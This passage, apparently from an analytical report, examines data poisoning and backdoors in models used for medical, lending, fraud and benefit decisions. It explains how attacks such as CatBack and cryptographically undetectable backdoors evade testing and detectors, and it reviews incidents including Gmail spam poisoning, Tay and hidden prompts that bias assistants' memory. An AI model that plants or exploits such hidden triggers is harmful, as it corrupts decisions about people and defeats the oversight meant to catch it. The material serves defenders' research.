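The amount of poison needed also depends on the type of error the attacker wants. Clean data rarely contradicts a backdoor with an unusual trigger, because almost no clean image contains the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues apply the same number to a different problem, in which 250 poisoned images in a million make a model miss early lung cancer in certain demographic groups. If the set contains 5,000 cancers from the targeted group and the attacker relabels 250 of them as clear, the model still learns from 4,750 correctly labelled ones. Making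 it miss cancers in that group would probably take far more poison than planting a backdoor.

### Eight scenarios and their estimated delays

Abtahi and colleagues did not attack any medical system themselves. They constructed eight hypothetical scenarios and estimated how long each attack would go unnoticed.

| Scenario | Assumed poison | Estimated delay | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
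| X-ray model misses pneumonia in one group | 250–300 images in a million | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model favours certain drugs | 100–200 of 1,000–5,000 examples | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | False feedback, no amount given | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Shared pathology model misclassifies rare cancers | Updates from one of 20–50 hospitals | More than a year | Medium |
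| Fake patients give scripted histories | 200–500 people | More than a year, or never | Low |
| Transplant model favours certain centres or groups | 500–1,000 of over 100,000 records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis model gives one group low priority for intensive care | 300–500 records | More than a year | Low |
| Supplier's general medical model contains a backdoor | 1,000–2,000 samples | More than a year | Medium |

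They give no scenario high confidence because none has direct support from healthcare studies. Medium confidence means that similar studies exist in related fields.

The delays are expert judgments, since nobody has measured how long such an attack takes to discover. They vary within the article, from "6 to 12 months" in the abstract to "often 12-24+ months" in the conclusion. One summary lists the delays among the empirical findings, although the authors elsewhere call them projections.

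Some of the arguments that detection would take a long time are still convincing. In the transplant scenario, doctors would have to compare survival over several years to notice a bias, and the United States performs only about 40,000 transplants a year. An existing inequality between groups could also hide an attack, because investigators might attribute the attack's effects to that inequality. The proposed defence, which looks for disagreements between several models, is also untested.

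### From a wrong scan to a legal finding

A patient in England who sues over a missed cancer must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this probably caused the harm. Courts judge a doctor's conduct by what a responsible body of doctors would accept. A doctor who relied on an authorised model that had passed its tests and was used by many other hospitals may well meet that standard. The patient might have a better claim against the hospital or the supplier for failing to protect the training data, but would need evidence of the tampering.

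A patient can lose a claim over a clear mistake if they can't prove that it caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a misdiagnosis delayed a man's cancer treatment by nine months and cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because his chance had been below 50% before the mistake. If a backdoor hid the cancers of a hundred patients with the same odds, about 17 more of them would be expected to die within ten years, but on the court's reasoning none of the hundred could claim for the lost chance of survival.

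Device reports could bring such cases together. US manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. But these periods start only when somebody connects the harm to the device. Diagnostic software misses some tumours even when it works normally, so one missed tumour gives a hospital little reason to suspect an attack.

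None of the medical experiments described here poisoned a model that decides insurance coverage or prior authorisation (the insurer's approval of treatment in advance). Kure and colleagues' experiment on insurance claims concerned fraud detection. The effects on coverage are therefore inferred from other kinds of model.

A poisoned coverage model could wrongly predict that a patient needs only a short stay in a rehabilitation centre, and the insurer could then refuse to pay for more. Most privately insured Americans can appeal and then ask for an independent medical review. The reviewer looks at the patient's records, which the poisoned model has not changed, and can correct the decision, but only for patients who appeal.

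An independent review gives less protection if the poisoned model helped make the diagnosis. The reviewer may read a report that wrongly describes a scan as clear and reasonably conclude that the treatment is unnecessary. A poisoned model can also recommend care the patient doesn't need, such as an MRI scan. If the doctor orders the scan, the insurer may be right not to pay, and the patient may get the bill.

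Disability benefits also depend on medical records. The US Social Security Administration requires objective medical evidence, such as a scan or laboratory result, before it accepts that an applicant has an impairment. The applicant's own account of pain is not enough. If a backdoor makes the software miss a spinal injury and the radiologist accepts the result, the applicant's file will contain a doctor's report of a normal spine.

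The applicant normally has 60 days to appeal. After that, the agency can reopen a disability insurance decision within 12 months for any reason, and within four years for a good reason such as important new evidence. If the hospital discovers the tampering after 18 months, it can have the original scan read again and the applicant can ask for a new decision. After five years, the agency usually could not reopen the case, even if the new reading proved that the injury was visible in the original scan.

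## Can testing show that a model has been poisoned?

A hospital or bank may be slow to discover tampering because the standard test can miss it. That test uses held-out data, the labelled cases that developers keep back from training, and these cases may not contain the trigger.

### The odds of meeting a trigger

Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in a share q of cases. A randomly chosen case lacks it with probability 1 − q, so n independent cases all lack it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that the test includes at least one trigger is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n.

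| Natural frequency of the trigger | Chance of at least one in 100,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 3 billion |

Even if a test happened to include the trigger, the bank would probably not detect the poisoning. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, like the fraud model in the first section, makes about 2,200 errors in 100,000 cases. That number typically varies by about 46 in either direction by chance, so one more error would look like noise. An attacker can also pick a trigger that never occurs by accident, and then no number of ordinary cases will reveal it.

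Held-out data can mislead in another way if it comes from the poisoned dataset. If 1% of the records carry the trigger and the attacker's false label, about 1% of the held-out cases will too. The model gives those cases the false label, and the test counts each one as a correct answer. To avoid this, the bank needs test cases from a separate source, with labels that somebody has checked.

A tester can also search for triggers. The loan table that Pleiter and colleagues attacked had 68 columns. If each column had ten plausible values, there would be about 50 million possible three-column triggers, and a tester could try them all on a fast model. There would be about a trillion five-column triggers, and the tester doesn't know how many columns the attacker used.

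### Outcomes that never arrive

Once a model is in use, its owner can compare its predictions with what happened, as guidance on validating bank models generally calls for. But the model's decisions determine which outcomes the owner sees. A lender, for example, sees repayments and defaults only from people it approved.

Suppose a lender approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and 350 of them default, a rate of 5%. A poisoned version of the model refuses 200 more people, all of whom would have repaid. The same 350 people default, now out of 6,800 approved, so the rate rises to 5.1%. Nobody would investigate that change, and in the lender's records the 200 look like bad risks that the model correctly refused. If the poisoned model had instead approved 200 more people who then defaulted, the losses would eventually have appeared in the accounts.

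Blocked payments leave slightly more evidence, because an honest customer may call to confirm the payment. But some customers simply pay another way, and a caller who insists that a payment is genuine may be the victim of a scam, so the bank can rarely prove that a blocked payment was legitimate. Hospitals similarly lack evidence about scans that the software marks as clear, because those patients usually don't get a biopsy.

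The lender could fill the gap by approving a random sample of the people its model refuses. In the example, 1% of the 3,200 refused applicants is 32 people, and only about two would come from the 200. Every cut-off excludes some good borrowers, so some of the other 30 would also repay, and those two would not stand out. A larger sample would reveal more but cost more in defaults, and a bank can hardly let suspected frauds through at random.

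### Poisoned records that look ordinary

A tester who has the training data can look for the poison there. *CatBack*, published in November 2025, shows that an attacker can hide it well in a table of numbers and categories. The attacker first replaces each category with a number that reflects how common it is, so that a single calculation can adjust every column. The attacker then calculates one change that pushes records towards a chosen answer while keeping them close to each column's most common value. The attacker applies this change to a small share of the records, relabels them and turns the substituted numbers back into categories.

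The experiments covered five public datasets, including card payments and personal incomes, and four models, including XGBoost. With 1% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases, and accuracy on clean records hardly changed. With 2% poisoned, it also succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on Google's automated training service, which gave no warning.

On the card data, at least 99.7% of payments with the trigger were classified as fraud at the 1% dose. The earlier fraud experiments had largely not tested this kind of attack, which harms innocent customers. However, only about 0.2% of the payments in that dataset are fraudulent, so labelling another 1% as fraud increases the number of fraud labels roughly sixfold, which a bank would notice if it counted them. The reverse attack, which makes payments look legitimate, also scored above 99%, but that figure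 is hard to interpret because the formula for success counts every payment with the trigger, and nearly all the payments were legitimate to begin with.

*CatBack* also reports results for two standard outlier detectors on the poisoned data. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the records at random and flags those that end up alone after only a few splits. DBSCAN groups records that lie close together and flags the rest.

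| Detector and dataset | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest, incomes | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 (2%) |
| Isolation Forest, forest types | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 (2%) |
| DBSCAN, incomes | 94 of 520 (18%) | 14,204 of 25,528 (56%) |
| DBSCAN, forest types | 2,123 of 9,296 (23%) | 63,079 of 455,513 (14%) |

Isolation Forest did worse than guessing. Picking 2% of the income records at random would have found about ten of the 520 poisoned ones. The method probably did badly because outlier detectors flag unusual records, while this attack moves records towards the most typical values.

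### How detection methods work, and how attackers adapt

More specialised filters examine how the model responds to its training data. Spectral Signatures takes the internal numbers that a network computes for each record, finds the direction in which records with the same label differ most, and removes those that lie farthest along it. This works when the poisoned records share a strong feature that sets them apart. In the *CatBack* tests, the experimenters told the filter what share of the data was poison, which a real bank would not know. The filter still failed in more than 75% of cases, and did best on the smallest dataset.

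Filters can also do harm. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) attacked models that predict a number, such as a patient's expected cost of care, instead of a category. Their attacker did not know which defence the victim used, and weighed the damage from each poisoned record against the risk of detection. Such an attacker can use more poisoned records and change each one less. The attack got past the existing filters, and some of them left the model less accurate than having no filter. The team's own filter, BayesClean, which assesses each record against the model's uncertainty about its prediction, improved on the older filters when the attack was stealthy and the amount of poison was significant.

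Other methods inspect the finished model. Beatrix measures how a network's internal features vary together and looks for a category whose pattern differs from the rest. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes training hundreds of clean and poisoned models, then training a detector to tell them apart. The detector may well miss an attack that differs from the examples it was trained on.

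Trigger reconstruction tries to infer a backdoor's trigger from the model's behaviour. For each category, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make the model put every input in that category. If an attacker has planted a backdoor, the category it targets should need an unusually small change. The method scores how far the size of each category's change is from the median, relative to the typical distance, and treats a score above 2 as suspicious.

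Every backdoored model in the *CatBack* tests scored below 2, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because four of the five datasets had only two categories. With two categories, the median lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the score is about 0.67 whether or not the model has a backdoor. All but one of the scores on these four datasets were between 0.66 and 0.69, and most of the Beatrix scores correspond to the same value. Neural Cleanse was fairly tested only on the forest data, which has seven categories, and there it missed the backdoor in all three models. A bank whose model chooses between "fraud" and "not fraud" should not rely on this scoring method.

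A defender can also try to damage the backdoor. Fine-pruning removes parts of a network and then briefly retrains it on clean data. *CatBack*'s summary lists it among the defences that failed, but the detailed results are mixed. On the card data, fine-pruning cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to 0.15% for one network, with no loss of accuracy, but only to 91% for another. Retraining on data that had drifted cut the attack's success to about 20% in one network but left it above 90% in another.

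*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes defences that work while the model is in use. One, Februus, finds the suspicious region of an incoming picture and cleans it before classification. This method is better suited to a trigger like a sticker on a face than to one in a loan application, which may consist of ordinary values spread over several columns.

Attackers can adapt to most of these methods, but doing so has drawbacks. In *CatBack*, for example, the attacker can design the trigger around records that the model already almost assigns to the chosen category. These records need smaller changes, so the poison is harder to filter out, but the attack works less well on small datasets.

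*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what an attacker can hide by falsifying labels alone. If a model can learn a trigger rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule too, by repeating the attacker's training procedure. This could help a lender that has already uncovered a batch of fraudulent loans find the rest. But it doesn't help a lender that has no examples of the trigger, and it doesn't show whether a model contains a backdoor.

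### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A supplier that trains the whole model can do more than falsify labels. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it work out which small details of an application to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. Snoogle sells this information to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

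The team proved that in some settings the bank could not discover this. They call a backdoor "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the problem's size. Their results differ depending on what the tester can see.

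| | Tester can only submit cases and read the answers | Tester also sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for the second kind of network, a statistical problem called sparse PCA |
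| What the supplier tampers with | The model, by adding a hidden check | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Can others copy the trigger? | No | Yes, after seeing one application before and after the change |

The result for testers who can only query the model uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Snoogle adds a hidden signature check to the classifier. The check treats some details of the application as a message and others as its signature, and if the signature is valid, it overrides the classifier's normal answer. This makes q in the formula for held-out tests so close to zero that no realistic number of tests would help. An expert who read the model's code might spot the check, but still could not produce a valid signature.

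Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is much harder. The main construction uses Random Fourier Features, a method in which the model approves or refuses according to the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

Here x is the application as a list of numbers. Normally the lists g and the numbers b are random, and training sets only the weights w. Snoogle instead draws each g from a rigged source, so that it looks random but its product with the secret key k is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the application therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and thus the decision. Without the key, finding the pattern in the g's is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

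In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software. They ran statistical tests and found no difference between clean and backdoored models in their weights or answers. This makes the threat more concrete, but passing standard tests doesn't prove that every efficient test would fail to detect the backdoor.

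The result for visible weights covers few practical systems. It applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. In most neural networks, training adjusts all the weights. Banks often use decision-tree methods such as XGBoost, and the proofs about visible weights do not cover those either. A later method, described in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), converts a network into a logic circuit, scrambles it cryptographically with the backdoor inside, and converts it back. It works for a much wider range of networks, but the scrambling is still impractical.

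Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show another weakness in the Random Fourier Features backdoor in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations that work even better, so an applicant might not need Snoogle's service. Their own backdoor works in some deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. It lets the supplier find two very different inputs that receive almost identical outputs. This differs from reversing a decision with a tiny change, but it could still produce false positives and false negatives.

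### Do the mathematical results of 2026 make these backdoors detectable?

Nobody has proved the assumptions behind these backdoors. Disproving one would be bad for encryption but could help a bank find the hidden pattern. Several results from 2026 were relevant enough to need checking.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the new algorithm is faster than the hypothesis allowed but does not run in polynomial time. The refutation does not affect the 2022 proofs, which assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problems they rely on.

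One of Anthropic's four November papers on lattices describes a quantum attack, found with unreleased Claude models, on lattice problems that have extra algebraic structure. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in lattices without that structure. The 2022 backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, so the attack does not undermine it. The attack is also far from practical. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. A panel of 21 cryptographers, cited in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, found that at the sizes used in current encryption standards, the attack is slower than older ones, which are themselves impractical.

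In August, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem that earlier research connects to lattices. If the proof is right, a tester might be able to detect the Random Fourier Features backdoor with a large enough quantum computer, but could not with an ordinary one. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) notes that several important steps are only sketched and that other researchers have not withdrawn a result that contradicts the claim.

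None of these results concerns sparse PCA, the assumption behind the second kind of network. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor needs no assumption to stay hidden, because the weights of clean and backdoored models follow almost the same distribution. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues use their cryptographic assumption to show that outsiders cannot find the same pairs of inputs themselves.

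### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't tell whether its model contains a backdoor may still be able to remove one, and could try training the model further. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rebuild any neural network so that the standard training method no longer changes it. A customer who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

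They also analysed smoothing, in which the bank runs the model on several slightly altered copies of an application and averages the answers. This removes any backdoor whose trigger is much smaller than the alterations. For example, varying the loan amount by £50 would defeat a trigger in its last digit but not one in the stated purpose of the loan. An attacker who knows how much the bank varies the inputs can choose a larger trigger. If the bank then varies them more, ordinary decisions become less accurate.

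*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers a stronger method for some problems, which corrects a model's errors without first detecting the poisoning. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Its main example is a tax authority that buys a fraud model from a dishonest supplier, but a faulty adding program shows the principle more simply. Suppose the program adds whole numbers that wrap around at some maximum, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, you pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it fails at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts, with a new u each time, is almost certainly right.

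The same method works against a backdoor because the attacker controls the suspicious input but not the random ones. The defender runs the model only on random cases that look like ordinary ones, where an accurate model is usually right, and calculates the answer for the suspicious case from the results. Smoothing lacks this protection because all its queries stay close to the suspicious case, and an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that region.

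The calculation requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different cases. The team proved that its method works when the correct answers come close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as a short decision tree. The method doesn't assume that the supplier is honest, but it does assume that the correct answers follow such a pattern, which may be hard to justify for credit or fraud. Repayment depends on illnesses and job losses that no application records, and the models that Pleiter and colleagues trained on loan records were right only about two-thirds of the time. Where the assumption does hold, the bank might be able to train a simple model itself, so the method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training one. The team describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually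 work in practice.

The bank also can't learn from removal whether there was a backdoor. If removal works, it protects future applicants, but the bank still won't know whether the old model wrongly refused earlier ones, or whom to contact if it did.

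## What has happened outside the laboratory?

Nobody knows how many poisoned models are in use, because a well-hidden backdoor can go undetected in testing. Attackers have tried to poison spam filters, and someone flooded a malware-sharing service with misleading files. But there is no publicly confirmed case of a bank, hospital, court or public body making a decision with legal effect because someone had deliberately poisoned a model. The closest guides to what such a case might look like are scandals in which authorities relied on a source of information that was wrong for other reasons.

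### Documented attacks

The clearest evidence comes from spam filters. In the mid-2000s, specialists still disagreed about whether spammers could poison a filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes tests in which adding random words to spam failed to get it past a filter and made the filter more accurate. It also reports that adding words typical of legitimate mail did get spam through. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues showed in the laboratory that poisoning could make a filter useless.

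By 2017, spammers were trying to poison Gmail's spam filter on a large scale. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to accept them. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them worked.

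Attackers also use false reports against innocent people. Bursztein mentions a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and many cases in which attackers added fake activity to other people's content, sometimes to get the owners punished. He classes these attacks as data poisoning, but a false report can also lead to a penalty without changing any model.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists the 2020 malware case in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The security company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one type of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Somebody had used a tool to make many altered copies of one sample and uploaded them to VirusTotal, which security companies use to share suspicious files. Most of the copies would not run, but several antivirus companies began to classify them as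 the ransomware. According to MITRE, the copies poisoned these companies' training data. Nobody has identified the uploader or established a motive, so the uploader may not have been trying to corrupt a classifier.

The July 2026 version of the catalogue had 68 case studies, of which 50 were exercises by researchers. Of the 18 real incidents, only VirusTotal and Tay involved poisoned training data. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users of the forum 4chan kept sending it racist messages until it produced similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Tay was not a classifier, and no decision about anyone's rights depended on it.

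Several of the other incidents involved stolen accounts or malicious software. For example, some attackers hid malware in model files that anyone could download. That malware gives an attacker control of the computer that opens the file, but it does not corrupt the model's answers.

The catalogue also includes cases in which attackers could have tampered with AI models. In 2020, a configuration error let an outside researcher into the private code store of Clearview AI, whose face-recognition tool police forces use. The researcher found keys to further storage, which contained data including 70,000 video samples. MITRE points out that someone with access to the training data could have made the tool misidentify people, but reports no tampering. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed stores of private software, which held over 1,000 different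 AI models. Outsiders could change the contents of about 70% of the stores.

Trend Micro says the case study it submitted to MITRE is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE lists it as an exercise and describes only what an attacker could have done. Counts of incidents therefore depend heavily on how each source classifies them. The word "poisoning" is also used for other kinds of manipulation. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft found 50 hidden prompts, from 31 companies, instructing AI assistants to remember a brand favourably. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning", but it changes the assistant's memory of a user's preferences, not its training data.

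### What practitioners report

Surveys can pick up incidents that never reach the news. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 people who work with machine learning, and 24 of them (17.3%) said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems. When asked for details, they described the following:

| What the respondent described | Number |
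|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| No usable detail | 9 |

In one of the two poisoning reports, the only detail was that systems had been "retrained to provide false outputs". According to the other, a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. This is the insider threat from the first section, though the motive was job security rather than fraud.

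Another respondent described an accident that looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one.

Respondents were more worried about ordinary security than about attacks on models. When Grosse and colleagues asked an open question about their biggest concerns, seven answers mentioned poisoning, while 35 raised security problems unrelated to machine learning. Many who considered poisoning irrelevant to them said that outsiders could not reach their training data. Restricting access is a reasonable defence against strangers, but it would not have stopped the dishonest labellers.

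The survey cannot show how common poisoning is in regulated decisions. The team recruited through personal contacts and online communities, only about seven respondents worked in finance or insurance, and people can report only the attacks they noticed. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a later survey of 271 practitioners, compares the attacks researchers study with the access attackers would have in practice. It links greater experience with AI to less use of public data, which is among the easier kinds to poison. That could be one reason few incidents have been reported, although, according to the same survey, real systems may be more exposed than its answers suggest.

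### Are such attacks rare, or do they go unnoticed?

Sceptics argue that criminals have easier ways to make money. In Kommersant's *Интеллекту тесно в банках* (2026), an article about Russian banks, an analyst at the security company Positive Technologies says that attacks on AI take considerable skill and time, while tricking people and installing malware still work. Experts in the article do not expect mass attacks on AI systems, but security companies and a bank executive predict that AI will play some part in 5% to 10% of targeted attacks on banks in 2026. That figure includes tricking chatbots into revealing confidential information, and the security companies have a reason to predict attacks because they sell protection.

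The frauds in MITRE's catalogue support the sceptics. Two people in China bought face photographs on the black market, turned them into video and used them to pass the Shanghai tax office's face check. They then sent invoices from a fake company and collected $77 million. In California, a man wore wigs to match forged driving licences, passed ID.me's identity check and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefit. Both schemes led an authority to accept a false identity without requiring a change to a model.

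Insiders often have simpler options too. A claims handler who can falsify thousands of training labels may also be able to approve a friend's claim. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants many wrong decisions over a long period, or who wants colleagues to take responsibility for them.

The argument that attacks have gone unnoticed is that they may leave little evidence. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) describes how the security company's researchers attacked an anomaly detector that learns which programs normally start which others. The detector combined daily records from 247 real computers, one of which the simulated attacker controlled. The attacker added 9,047 false records to a total of about 22.5 million, or 0.04%. This lowered the alert level for a suspicious action from 50 to 30, on a scale where higher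 numbers mean greater suspicion. The researchers concluded that ordinary drift could easily have caused the same changes in the model. A stronger attack lowered another action's level from 40 to 10, but it needed about 345,000 records and changed the model so much that a routine check of its thresholds should have caught it.

An organisation that blames drift will retrain the model and report nothing. We can also use the formula for the odds of meeting a trigger in a test to judge how much we can infer from the absence of known cases. If half of all attacks become public, five attacks would have a 97% chance of producing at least one known case. If only one in a hundred becomes public, 100 attacks would still have a 37% chance of producing none. Nobody knows the true share, but it is probably high for crude attacks that make a model obviously worse and low for a backdoor used a few times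 a year.

Poisoning attacks by ordinary criminals seem more likely to be rare than hidden. Other hidden crimes against classifiers come to light through arrests and the sale of tools. For example, MITRE lists ProKYC, a deepfake tool that criminals can buy to get past the identity checks of financial companies, but no comparable product for poisoning a bank's model. This reasoning is weaker for a dishonest supplier or a foreign intelligence service, which would not need to advertise. In medicine, even researchers who warn about poisoning do not say that it is happening. Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) stresses that the study by Abtahi and colleagues does not claim that health systems are under attack.

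The sceptics also argue that unintentional error is a larger threat than poisoning, and this argument has much stronger support. Court records and official reviews document tens of thousands of wrong findings from systems that nobody had poisoned.

| Case | People or cases affected | Error | How it surfaced | Time before it surfaced | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment benefit | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | Software treated mismatched records and unanswered questions as fraud | Appeals and lawsuits | About 2 years | Refunds and a $20 million settlement |
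| Post Office Horizon | About 1,000 convictions | Faulty accounting software showed false shortfalls | Branch managers' campaign and lawsuit | About 20 years until a court confirmed the faults | Convictions quashed by Parliament; compensation |
| Massachusetts drug laboratory | More than 21,000 convictions dismissed | A chemist falsified tests | A breach of evidence rules | About 8 years | Mass dismissal of convictions |
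| TransUnion | 8,185 people in the main lawsuit | Software matched names to a sanctions list without checking birth dates | A customer wrongly flagged while buying a car in 2005 sued | About 3 years | Damages, reduced on appeal, then a $9 million settlement |

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. The system followed written rules and did not learn from data. One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over the 13 weeks of a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks, then lost their job and claimed benefit for the last six, would seem to have earned $500 in each week on benefit.

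The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, it could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The agency demanded the benefit back plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. A person who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, after claimants began to sue. It later reviewed 40,195 findings that the system had made alone and 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. It reversed 85% of the automatic findings and 44% of the others, which is still a very high error rate. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but the two groups of cases could also have differed in other ways. By 2017, the state had refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment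 Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. A court gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement in 2024.

A poisoned fraud model could cause the same harm if an agency treated its output as a finding and a person's failure to respond as confirmation. However, errors as common as Michigan's are easy to find. A reviewer checking ten random automatic findings would have expected eight or nine to be wrong. If a backdoor had instead produced 50 false findings among 40,000, a random sample of ten would have had only about a 1% chance of including one.

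### The Post Office Horizon convictions

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the branch manager responsible. About 1,000 people were convicted, according to the public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025. Many others avoided prosecution by paying back money they had never taken.

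The High Court confirmed the managers' suspicions in December 2019, in a case brought by 555 of them. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely without the manager's knowledge. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the software. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own. By June 2025, the compensation schemes had awarded more than £1 billion.

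The position of the accused is the strongest parallel with poisoning. The prosecutor and its supplier controlled the system and its records, and the legal presumption that computers work properly made it harder for a manager to challenge them. The remote access is also relevant because someone who can secretly edit the underlying data can create a false record without changing the program.

The managers had two advantages that the victim of a backdoor might lack. Fujitsu kept logs of known errors, which became important evidence in court, but an attacker leaves no such list. Hundreds of managers also had similar stories, and they still took two decades to win. If a poisoner had targeted five branches, only five people would have had similar stories, and they would have had to find one another.

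### The Massachusetts drug laboratory

The Massachusetts scandal is the closest of these cases to poisoning because the errors were deliberate. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state laboratory in Boston from 2003, tested suspected drugs for criminal prosecutions. She admitted that she had sorted samples by appearance, tested only a few from each group and reported results for all of them. She had also sometimes added drugs to samples that had tested negative.

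This corrupted the check as well as the original result, because a second chemist who tested an altered sample would correctly find a drug in it. A bank faces the same problem when it tests a model on held-out cases from the poisoned dataset.

Dookhan's colleagues had noticed that she worked unusually fast, but the inquiry began only after staff discovered in June 2011 that she had taken 90 samples without signing them out. The state closed the laboratory in August 2012, and she pleaded guilty the following year. In *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), the state's highest court considered defendants who had pleaded guilty in cases where Dookhan had signed the drug certificate. It ruled that they did not have to prove that she had tampered with their own sample, but they did have to show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about her conduct.

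Even with that help, reviewing cases one at a time was too slow. In January 2017, in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney*, the court ordered prosecutors to say which convictions they could still defend. They chose a few hundred, and in April the court dismissed more than 21,000 others.

This remedy worked because each certificate carried the chemist's name, so the state could list the affected cases. A bank or hospital could do the same only if each file recorded which version of the model produced the result. The court's approach to proof would suit poisoning cases well, because a wrongly flagged person can rarely show that tampering, rather than ordinary error, caused the flag.

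### The watch-list matches in TransUnion v. Ramirez

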